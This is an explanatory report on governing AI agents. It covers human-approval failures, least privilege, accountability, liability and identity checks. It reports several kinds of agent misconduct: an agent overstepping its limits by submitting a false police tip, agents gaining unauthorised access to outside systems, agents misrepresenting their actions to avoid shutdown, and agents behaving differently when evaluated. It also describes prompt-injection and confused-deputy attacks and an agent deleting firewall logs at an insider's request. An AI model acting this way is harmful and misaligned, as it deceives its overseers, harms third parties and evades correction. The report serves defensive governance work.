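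These laws apply to model developers because their thresholds depend on who trains a model and how large that company is. In California, a frontier model is one whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The hotel group in the example has trained no such model, so it would have no duties under SB 53 however much freedom it gave its recruitment agent. California's safety frameworks also cover different harms from the EU's high-risk rules. They address catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An agent that unfairly rejects applicants or pays a fraudulent seller would cause far less harm than that, and anyone it harmed would have to rely on other laws.

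## Limits on an agent's powers and human approval

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk agents but does not specify which actions need a person's approval, so organisations must rely on voluntary guidance for practical detail. IMDA and the Australian Signals Directorate, with its five partner agencies, recommend broadly the same sequence of controls. An organisation first decides whether a task suits an agent and how risky the task is. It then restricts the agent's tools and data, chooses which steps need a person's approval, tests the agent, releases it in stages, monitors it, and rolls it back if something goes wrong.

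In several experiments published in 2026, people approved a large share of the unsafe actions that agents proposed, and in the largest experiment they approved most of them.

### Choosing a task and scoring its risk

IMDA's full list of risk factors covers both the impact of a failure and its likelihood.

| Factor | Affects | Example of lower risk | Example of higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Impact | Summarises internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions |
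| Sensitive data | Impact | Uses public information | Uses customers' personal data, especially with memory that lasts between sessions |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reads a database | Changes the database, or operates a whole computer |
| Reversibility | Impact | Schedules meetings | Emails outsiders or enters into contracts |
| External systems | Both | Uses an internal knowledge base | Browses the web or sends data to other companies |
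| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Extracts action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Outside supplier | Likelihood | In-house agent, fully visible | Vendor's agent, with limited transparency |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working in sequence | Several agents making decisions together |

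IMDA does not weight these factors or set a score above which an organisation should avoid using an agent. To make the assessment more rigorous, it suggests threat modelling, which means working out the specific steps an attacker could take, and taint tracing, which means following untrusted data through the workflow to see what it can reach. For the hotel group's recruitment agent, a taint trace would start with a stranger's CV and show that its text reaches a model with access to a payment card.

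Some tasks don't need an agent, and IMDA notes that ordinary software with fixed steps may serve them better. For other tasks, the organisation must decide whether it can accept the risk that remains after it has applied its controls.

The six agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks is a stricter starting point. It would probably rule out one of IMDA's own case studies, in which Bank of Singapore uses agents to draft memos on the source of a customer's wealth, because the agents work from very sensitive records, such as tax submissions and property documents. The agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and staff validate the result. IMDA presents this as a good example of limited autonomy.

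The agencies nevertheless recommend controls for high-impact actions, partly because an agent may go beyond its intended task. They want developers to ensure that an agent approved for low-risk work cannot move into riskier activities by itself.

### Restricting tools, data and permissions

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. For example, IMDA suggests that a coding assistant with up-to-date software documentation may not need a general web search tool.

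IMDA prefers limits enforced by software outside the model over instructions in the model's prompt. If a company instructs an agent never to delete files, the model may misinterpret the instruction or an attacker may override it. But if the agent's account has no permission to delete files, the agent cannot delete them, whatever the model outputs. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an incident in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

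Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, places external limits on its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director chooses which employee records the agent may use and sets the maximum total it may transfer. A secure hardware environment checks every action against those limits and blocks any that break them. Salaries and bank details stay inside that environment, so an attacker who manipulates the agent cannot make it reveal them.

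If software checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, an attacker can later exploit an approval that no longer makes sense. The six agencies therefore recommend verifying the agent's identity and authority at every request. They also say that agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and that high-risk agents should run separately from other systems and be unable to alter logs.

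The agencies illustrate the danger of excessive permissions with a hypothetical procurement agent, which approves purchases and corresponds with vendors:

1. To avoid friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only once, at deployment.
2. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions.
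3. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow. Through the tool, the attacker gains the use of all the agent's permissions.
4. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The logs show a trusted agent at work, which delays detection.

Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with few privileges manipulates a highly privileged program into acting for them. The compromised tool was low-risk on its own, but the agent's powers made it dangerous.

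Least privilege would limit the damage most directly. If the procurement agent could prepare payments but not approve them, the attacker could not send money through the agent alone. Checking permissions at every request would help less if the agent could still approve payments, because each fraudulent request would pass. A useful check would have to examine the payment itself, for instance by comparing the payee and amount with an order that a person had already approved.

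Organisations also have to decide what happens when a control fails. The six agencies recommend fail-safe defaults, so that an agent stops and refers the matter to a person when a situation is uncertain. IMDA similarly advises denying an action if human supervisors are unreachable, or if the action is new and nobody has set an approval policy for it.

### How Dayos sorted its IT requests

Dayos, a Singapore-based enterprise software company, replaced its internal ticketing system with an agent that handles every IT request from its staff. In a case study in IMDA's framework, the company describes scoring each type of ticket before launch on three questions: how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to place each type in one of three tiers.

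| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Resolve the ticket with the user, without an engineer |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
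| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

Out of every 1,000 tickets, engineers approve the agent's proposed fixes for about 300 and handle about 100 themselves. The other 600 never reach an engineer, although a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. If engineers had to approve all 900 tickets the agent works on, they would have three times as many requests to review and less time for each.

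The third question, about the feasibility of oversight, usefully adds to IMDA's risk factors. Without it, a company might assign a person to approve actions that nobody has the time or information to judge.

The scheme has two possible weaknesses. First, an action can be reversible even though its consequences are not. An engineer can reset a password again, but if the agent first reset it for an impostor, the impostor may already have copied files. Second, Dayos sets the rules for each type of ticket, but the agent reads each ticket and judges its urgency and complexity, so an attacker could try to describe a permissions change as a routine access request. Dayos would be better protected if the agent's account lacked permission to make Tier 3 changes, however the agent classified the ticket.

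Dayos reports that it retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licensing costs. The case study shows how a company can assign levels of autonomy, but it gives no error rates, so it is less informative about how safe the result is.

### Where a person must approve

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in healthcare or edits to sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as payments and permanent deletions. It also recommends approval when an agent behaves unusually, for example by choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own limits, such as a maximum price for purchases the agent makes without asking them.

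The six agencies add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. They propose quarantining any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. For high-stakes actions, they suggest requiring agreement among several agents as well as a person's approval.

IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short and make the risk clear, instead of presenting long logs. A yes or no may be enough for access to a database. For a complex plan, it may be better to let the person edit the plan first, and for a high-risk action, the organisation can require a written justification.

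Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval for a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system) can last for a project. CodeBuddy explains the effects of complex commands in plain language. It can also request approval again if a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. Long-lasting approvals reduce interruptions, but one careless click can authorise many later actions.

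### How well approval works

Human approval can fail because people tend to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has performed reliably (automation bias). It can also fail when people receive so many requests that they stop reading them properly (alert fatigue). Agents also work faster than people can follow, so an organisation must either make the agent wait or let some actions proceed before anyone has reviewed them.

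Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with alert fatigue.

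The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Data from normal use are less conclusive. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of individual permission requests, but most of those requests are probably harmless. It is more telling that users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests.

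Approvals can also fail when people are paying attention, because a single request may not contain the information they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and only someone who knows how the agent made the report would see the problem.

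Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
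| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People clearly approved fewer unsafe actions when they were shown more information, but they took more than twice as long. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence helped further, since the 95% credible interval ran from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The study was small and exploratory. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

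Yan tested whether standing rules could reduce the burden of approval. In a preregistered study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. People who decided on every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. A second group decided only on the actions that an automated reviewer referred to them, and blocked 53.9%. A third group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's.

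The rules disappointed mainly because participants chose "ask" 81% of the time, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. In the first group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was away. The comparison is also flawed because Yan later recruited extra participants for the rules group alone instead of assigning everyone at random.

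People do even worse when an attacker has compromised the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks in nine scenarios, such as choosing a job candidate with the help of a compromised recruitment agent. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, although 75.3% felt confident that they could perceive risks from AI. Technical experts were more susceptible in some scenarios because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output.

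Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions with little scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to examine the actions less, which suggests that approval is often weakest where agents have the most freedom. All of these results are self-reported.

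Some users turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of agents and file systems, linked user review to 105 of the 290 reports it covered. In 80 of the 105, actions had gone through under automatic approval, which some users chose to avoid hundreds of requests per session. Uninformative requests played a part in 31 of the 105, some of which were also among the 80. One such request was for a routine-looking command that ran a script whose contents the user couldn't see.

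### How organisations can make approval more reliable

IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight. Organisations can measure the override rate, the share of actions that reviewers reject or change, since a very low rate may mean that reviewers approve everything automatically. They can also measure response time, since very quick decisions may indicate fatigue. Organisations can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm, and train staff to recognise common failures.

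These measures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A low override rate could mean that the reviewers are careless or that the agent is good. Quick decisions are not always bad. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the combined consequence decided faster than those who read the full log, and did not approve more unsafe actions.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an eye-tracking study of people who supervise coding agents, helps explain the difficulty. It distinguishes how careful people think they are, what they visibly do to check an agent's work, and whether they find and fix a defect the researchers planted. IMDA's two measures concern visible behaviour. An organisation could measure effectiveness more directly by occasionally inserting harmless but clearly unacceptable requests and counting how many its reviewers reject, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

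IMDA advises keeping requests short, but the shortest description produced the most unsafe approvals in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Longer records have drawbacks too. In three user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's actions. A new interface increased their confidence, especially when they were wrong. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often skipped the reasoning that agents displayed because reading it took too much time. IMDA also warns that this reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

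A better approval request would probably be short, state the action's consequence, and include evidence that is easy to check. Li and colleagues similarly found that warnings worked best when they interrupted the user and took little effort to verify.

Organisations can also reduce the number of approval requests. Dayos asks engineers to approve only moderately risky tickets. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, lets coding agents run some commands freely inside a sandbox, where mistakes can do less damage. This seems safer than asking people to approve everything and relying on them to stay alert.

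IMDA suggests using automated review alongside human oversight. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic sells the product, and the comparison covered only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often auto mode blocks harmless ones. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Automated review is also less effective if it only passes difficult cases to a person. In Yan's study, the automated reviewer referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

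*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervision may also gradually erode the skills it depends on. IMDA has a related concern about junior staff who no longer do the basic work they used to learn from. It advises employers to identify the core skills of each job and make sure people keep practising them.

### Testing, staged release and rollback

IMDA recommends testing both the agent's whole workflow and its final output before release. Testers should check whether the agent completes the task, uses the right tools with the right permissions, and seeks human approval when it should. Because an agent may respond differently to the same input, testers should repeat the tests and vary the conditions.

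Testers also need to attack the limits. City Developments Limited, a Singaporean property company, tested whether its internal agent would reveal data to employees not authorized to see it. Its testers logged in with restricted accounts and gradually steered the conversation towards forbidden subjects. For instance, they used an account limited to property data to ask about a hotel's revenue. In another trial, Google and several Singaporean agencies found that an agent operating a computer sometimes followed malicious instructions to visit arbitrary web addresses.

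The six agencies point out that some agents behave differently under evaluation, which is one reason tests cannot show for certain how an agent will behave after release. The agencies and IMDA therefore recommend releasing agents gradually. An organisation can begin with experienced users, a few trusted tools or low-risk systems, and expand only if the results are good.

GovTech followed this approach with two coding assistants in October 2025. At first only its own employees could use them, on systems that were not critical infrastructure and held less sensitive data. The assistants could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol while GovTech built central logging and a process for connecting to approved servers. In the second phase, GovTech is extending access to developers in other government agencies, and then to contractors.

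After releasing an agent, the organisation has to notice problems quickly enough to act. IMDA suggests automatic alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access or repeated calls to the same tool. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones should halt the agent until a person has investigated. This requires records, but only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

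Changes to the agent need review too. IMDA would allow a lighter process for small edits to a prompt, but may require a full governance review for a new model or more autonomy. The six agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of the agent so that operators can return to one that behaved well. They also recommend withdrawing some of an agent's access or autonomy after a failure.

Restoring an earlier version of an agent does not undo what the agent has already done. If the organisation in the agencies' scenario rolled back its procurement agent, it could prevent further fraudulent payments, but it would still have to recover the money already sent. For irreversible actions, the organisation has to rely on the limits and approvals that apply before the agent acts.

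## Who answers for what an agent does

When an agent sends money to a fraudster, somebody has to explain what happened and somebody has to bear the loss. Official documents tend to call both "accountability", a word with at least three meanings. It can mean that a particular person or organisation must answer for the agent, that records exist from which investigators can reconstruct events, or that somebody is legally liable to compensate the people harmed.

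An organisation can have one of these without the others. In the six cyber security agencies' procurement scenario, a finance director might be formally responsible for the agent, while the logs show only actions by a trusted agent. Neither fact determines whether the organisation, its software supplier or its bank bears the loss.

### Which kind of accountability each framework asks for

Most of the guidance on agents concerns the first two meanings. People seeking compensation have to turn to general liability law, including the EU's recently revised Product Liability Directive and California's recent AB 316.

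| Framework | Who must answer | Records | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework (voluntary) | People inside the organisation, and its vendors, with defined responsibilities | Logging and monitoring are core components of an agent | None |
| Six agencies' guidance (voluntary) | Designers or operators decide which actions need approval | Logs that high-risk agents cannot alter | None |
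| Japan's business guidelines (voluntary) | A designated responsible person | Traceability and documentation | None |
| EU AI Act (binding) | Provider and deployer | Automatic logs for high-risk systems | None, though authorities can impose fines |
| UK regulators' statements (explain existing law) | The business, and senior managers in finance | Depends on the existing law | Depends on the existing law |
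| Revised Product Liability Directive (binding once in national law) | Manufacturer and some others in the supply chain | No logging duty, but courts can order disclosure | Yes, for certain kinds of damage |
| California's AB 316 (binding) | Whoever developed, modified or used the AI | None | Removes one defence but creates no new claim |

If a recruitment agent unfairly rejects an applicant, the applicant can complain to an authority under the EU AI Act, and the authority may fine the provider. The Act does not provide for damages, so the applicant must seek them under other law.

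### How Singapore divides responsibility

Companies usually assign responsibility by the steps of a process. At an insurer, for example, one employee might check the documents for a claim and another approve the payment. IMDA points out that agents complicate this arrangement, which depends on a fixed workflow. If an agent chooses its own steps, it may combine the two checks or skip one, and then neither employee's job description matches what happened. Responsibility also becomes diffuse when several companies each supply part of the agent.

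IMDA therefore advises organisations to define responsibilities both internally and with outside vendors, and to revise them as the technology changes. Version 1.5 of its framework separates platform providers from the system providers or app developers who build particular products. Together with model developers, deployers and users, that makes five kinds of party. The hotel group's recruitment agent shows what each might control:

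| Party | In the recruitment example | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Supplier of the language model | Training, documentation of known weaknesses, new versions |
| Platform provider | Company whose service runs agents and connects them to tools | Available permissions, connections, default logging |
| System provider | Software company that sells the recruitment agent | Instructions, choice of tools, built-in limits and approval points |
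| Deployer | Hotel group | Whether to use the agent, access to data and payment cards, supervision |
| User | Recruiter | Requests to the agent and decisions about its proposals |

The right-hand column is an inference from how such products usually work, and a contract may divide the work differently. Still, control is a sensible basis for dividing responsibility. Suppose hidden instructions in a CV cause the agent to buy something. The model developer could have made its model more resistant to such instructions, but didn't know the agent would hold a payment card. The software company chose to let one agent both read strangers' documents and spend money, and the hotel group supplied the card, so those two were best placed to prevent the purchase.

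The recruiter had much less control. IMDA wants organisations to tell users what they are responsible for and what the agent can do. It would be unfair to hold a recruiter responsible for a purchase they didn't know the agent could make. A recruiter who approved the purchase would bear some responsibility, but people approved many unsafe actions in the experiments on human approval, so an organisation can't reasonably assume that an employee's approval ends its own responsibility.

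A contract between the software company and the hotel group can determine which of them ultimately pays, but it can't take away any claim an applicant has against either company under general law.

### Records that can explain an agent's actions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies treat accountability as a separate category of risk. One difficulty is that an agent's decisions are often opaque. A log may record that an agent called a payment tool but not why. The agent's own explanation is not dependable either, since it may, the agencies warn, misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down or constrained.

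Delegation adds steps that an investigator must trace, especially when agents create sub-agents without a person's involvement. Suppose a traveller's agent starts a sub-agent to compare hotels, the sub-agent contacts a booking company's agent, and that agent starts another to take the payment. If the last agent charges the wrong amount, the investigator needs to know which person or agent started each one and what permission it received. A sub-agent that ran for less than a minute under its parent's credentials may have left no separate record.

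Shared credentials cause a similar problem. The agencies warn that attackers can steal the secret keys agents use to identify themselves, especially if several agents share a key. Even without a theft, agents that share a key are indistinguishable in any log that identifies them by key. If an attacker steals a key, even a complete log may attribute the attacker's actions to the wrong party.

Records may also be spread across several systems. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent sorts customer support tickets and retrieves account information. An attacker compromises an outside supplier's scheduling component, uses the agent's outdated permissions to reach sensitive account functions, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. An investigator might need logs from the supplier and from three agents. Unless the logs share an identifier for the original request,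 the investigator has to match entries by time, which is unreliable when agents handle many requests at once.

An agent can even destroy the evidence. The agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the insider doesn't belong to the IT group that should control such changes. Cases like this are why the agencies advise protecting logs from agents.

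IMDA wants logs to cover an agent's actions, decisions and interactions across all its components. For a disputed payment that involved several agents, a record of tool calls, inputs and approvals would not be enough. The logs would also have to show:

- the original request, and the person or system that made it
- the identity and version of each agent involved, and which agent delegated to which
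- the permission each agent relied on.

Detailed logs may contain customers' personal data or the contents of private messages, so organisations need to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

### Why attribution weakens across organisations

An insurer that runs all the agents in its claims pipeline holds all their logs, but it may still struggle to establish which agent made the first mistake. A customer whose claim was wrongly rejected doesn't need to know, because the insurer is the principal of every agent and has to answer for the mistake whichever one made it.

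Under shared governance, the first task is to establish which organisation's agent caused the harm. Suppose a buyer's agent overpays in a marketplace because a seller's agent gave it false information. The evidence is in the seller's logs, which the seller has a reason to withhold. Members of the marketplace therefore have to agree in advance what everyone must record, how long to keep it, and who can demand to see it after a dispute.

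In an open environment, a buyer may be able to trace the other agent only to an account name. The buyer may not know who owns the agent or which country the owner lives in, and no marketplace operator can order the owner to disclose anything. Police and courts can, but using their powers across borders is slow and makes little sense for a loss of 50 dollars. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that some risks are not the responsibility of any existing actor.

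They also raise the possibility that agents will gradually come to communicate with each other in forms that people can't read. People might then learn very little from a complete log, even if a single organisation held all of it.

### Why dismissing an agent doesn't work

After attributing harm to an agent, an organisation needs a way to prevent further harm. Employers can dismiss people, and professional bodies can expel them. These sanctions deter misconduct because people lose income and standing, and can't easily take on a new identity. An agent has no salary to lose, and its owner can delete its account and start an identical copy under a new name.

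This undermines deterrence because a self-interested owner is deterred only if the probability of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, is greater than the gain from cheating. Suppose a fraud earns $200 and the marketplace catches half of all frauds. If the only penalty is exclusion and a new account costs $5, the expected loss is $2.50, so fraud pays. If the owner must also put down a $500 deposit, which the marketplace keeps after a proven fraud, the expected loss rises to $252.50 and fraud no longer pays.

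An owner with a valuable record would also lose more from being excluded, because they would lose the benefit of an established name. But this gives little protection against new accounts. Deposits discourage honest newcomers too, and they require someone trustworthy to decide whether fraud has occurred.

Effective sanctions therefore have to penalise the principal, for instance through fines or lost deposits, or change how the agent works. An organisation can do the latter by removing the agent's permissions, rewriting its instructions or replacing its model. Suspending one account leaves every other copy of the agent running.

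### Who pays for the harm

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If a defect in an agent causes damage, its manufacturer is liable even if it was not careless. The maker of a defective component, potentially including the underlying model, can also be liable. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, while older products remain under rules from 1985.

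Several of the rules suit agents quite well. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after release. A manufacturer generally can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was an update, or a missing security update, within its control.

Under the directive, a third party's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person if a product defect also contributed to the damage. If a court decided that an agent was defective because it obeyed instructions an attacker had hidden in web pages, the manufacturer couldn't reduce the compensation by blaming the attacker.

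Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Good logs can help a manufacturer rebut these presumptions.

The directive's main limitation is the damage it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. A family may have a claim if a defective agent deletes their photographs, but a traveller whose agent overpays for a flight does not, because financial loss alone is not enough. The directive also wouldn't help the organisation in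 the procurement scenario, or an applicant whose only complaint is discrimination. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

People outside these categories have to rely on contract, negligence or other national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or show that others were partly at fault. The law doesn't decide how a software company and its customer should divide the damages.

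A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate him. The chatbot only gave information, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. However, it would be strange if a company had to answer for its chatbot's false statements but not for purchases made by an agent it had given a payment card.

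*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a US federal court in California, concerns the supplier's responsibility. A job applicant sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen candidates, for discrimination. In July 2024 the judge allowed part of the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was legally the employers' agent because they had delegated hiring functions to it. The ruling did not establish that Workday had discriminated, but it suggests that the software company in the recruitment example could face a claim in the United States along with the hotel group.

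### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted an invented tip about a real unsolved homicide late on 18 July 2026. In an automated test, the model had to come up with example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. One page described the homicide and contained a police tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page didn't describe a perpetrator. It submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty.

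Anthropic's instructions prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. Claude therefore had to judge whether a submission was destructive, which is a weaker safeguard than software that blocks submissions. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the tip under sensitive forms that Claude submitted "when it should not have". Anthropic, which was the developer, system provider and deployer, is responsible for the gap in the instructions.

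The police had little chance of noticing the false tip, because it arrived through a form intended for people and nothing in it showed that a model had written it. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The spam filter kept the tip from wasting investigators' time, but it could equally have let it through.

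Anthropic had a record of the tip but failed to review it promptly. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it.

Earlier incidents had exposed that weakness. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

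Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The scan missed a group of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used an initial filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

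Anthropic published those results on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the false tip. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the company considers the tip much less serious than the intrusions, and the filter looked for signs of internet access in general. But they show how hard it is to find one unwanted action in hundreds of millions of records when nobody has defined what to look for.

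Anthropic did not tell the police until about nine or ten days after the discovery. The police say that it notified them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, while Anthropic gives the date as 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete". The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

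No specific reporting deadline for AI incidents seems to have applied. The deadlines in California's and New York's frontier AI laws concern much more serious events. Even if such a deadline had covered the tip, it would have started only when Anthropic discovered the incident. Anthropic would therefore have met California's 15-day deadline even though 72 days had passed before the discovery. Deadlines that start at discovery do little to encourage companies to detect incidents sooner.

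The voluntary American practices on control incidents cover detection. It is debatable whether they would cover this incident, because a control incident must be uninstructed and must breach the operator's policies or safeguards. Anthropic had told the model to perform tasks on web pages and had not forbidden it to submit forms. An organisation with loosely worded instructions could therefore have fewer "incidents" than one with strict instructions, even if their agents behaved identically.

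Anthropic publicly answered for the tip. It briefed the White House about the cases that involved government agencies, notified each agency, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. It also built software that blocked all the reported cases in tests. These measures change what its agents can do, which is more useful than withdrawing one model.

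Legal liability is less likely. Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to give police information about a crime when you know you have none, but nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it. A civil claim would require someone who was harmed, and the tip never reached an investigator. AB 316 would make no difference, since it only removes a defence to an existing claim. If the police had questioned an innocent person because of the tip, that person might have had a claim, and the wording of Anthropic's instructions would probably have been central to it.

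Much of the public account of what the model did and why comes from Anthropic, though the police confirmed the date and content of the submission from their own records. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the company's voluntary disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

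## How agents are identified and judged trustworthy

The Philadelphia police could not tell that an AI model had filled in their tip form. A digital credential could have shown them that the sender was Claude, run by Anthropic, but not whether the tip was true. Trusting an agent involves several separate judgements, and governance frameworks help with some much more than others.

Suppose the hotel group's recruitment agent contacts a rail company's booking agent to buy tickets for 12 applicants. The rail company has four questions:

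- Which agent is this?
- Who stands behind it?
- What is it allowed to do?
- How has it behaved in the past?

Answering three of these questions well may not answer the fourth. The rail company might confirm that the agent belongs to the hotel group and is allowed to spend €600, but still lose money because the agent habitually reserves seats and cancels them at the last minute.

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on expectations about its ability, benevolence and integrity. Checks on identity and authority give the rail company somebody to pursue if the deal goes wrong. Evidence about ability and integrity has to come mostly from the agent's past conduct or from inspecting the agent itself.

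| Framework | Which agent? | Who stands behind it? | What may it do? | How has it behaved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | Unique identity that others can verify cryptographically | Link to a user, department or supervising agent | Narrow, time-limited permissions | Monitoring of the organisation's own agents |
| Six agencies' guidance | Own keys or certificates, listed in a registry | Assigned responsibility for errors | Minimum privileges, checked at every request | Monitoring, plus one line on reputation scores |
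| NIST's concept paper | Questions about identifiers | Questions about linking agents to people | Questions about delegation and least privilege | Logging, but nothing on reputation |

All three documents deal with conduct to some extent, but mainly through records that stay inside the organisation that runs the agent. The rail company cannot read the hotel group's logs, so the logs don't help it decide whether to sell the tickets.

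### An identity check, step by step

The check begins with a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent signs messages with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. An issuer, which may be the hotel group's own IT department, signs a certificate linking the public key to the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise developers to give each agent its own keys or certificates, so that no two agents share an identity.

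Many organisations skip this step. Fisher reports that people commonly share their own passwords with agents or give them an API key, a secret string that a program presents to use a service. The key doesn't prove who is presenting it, so anyone who finds it in a configuration file or a log can use the service as if they were the agent.

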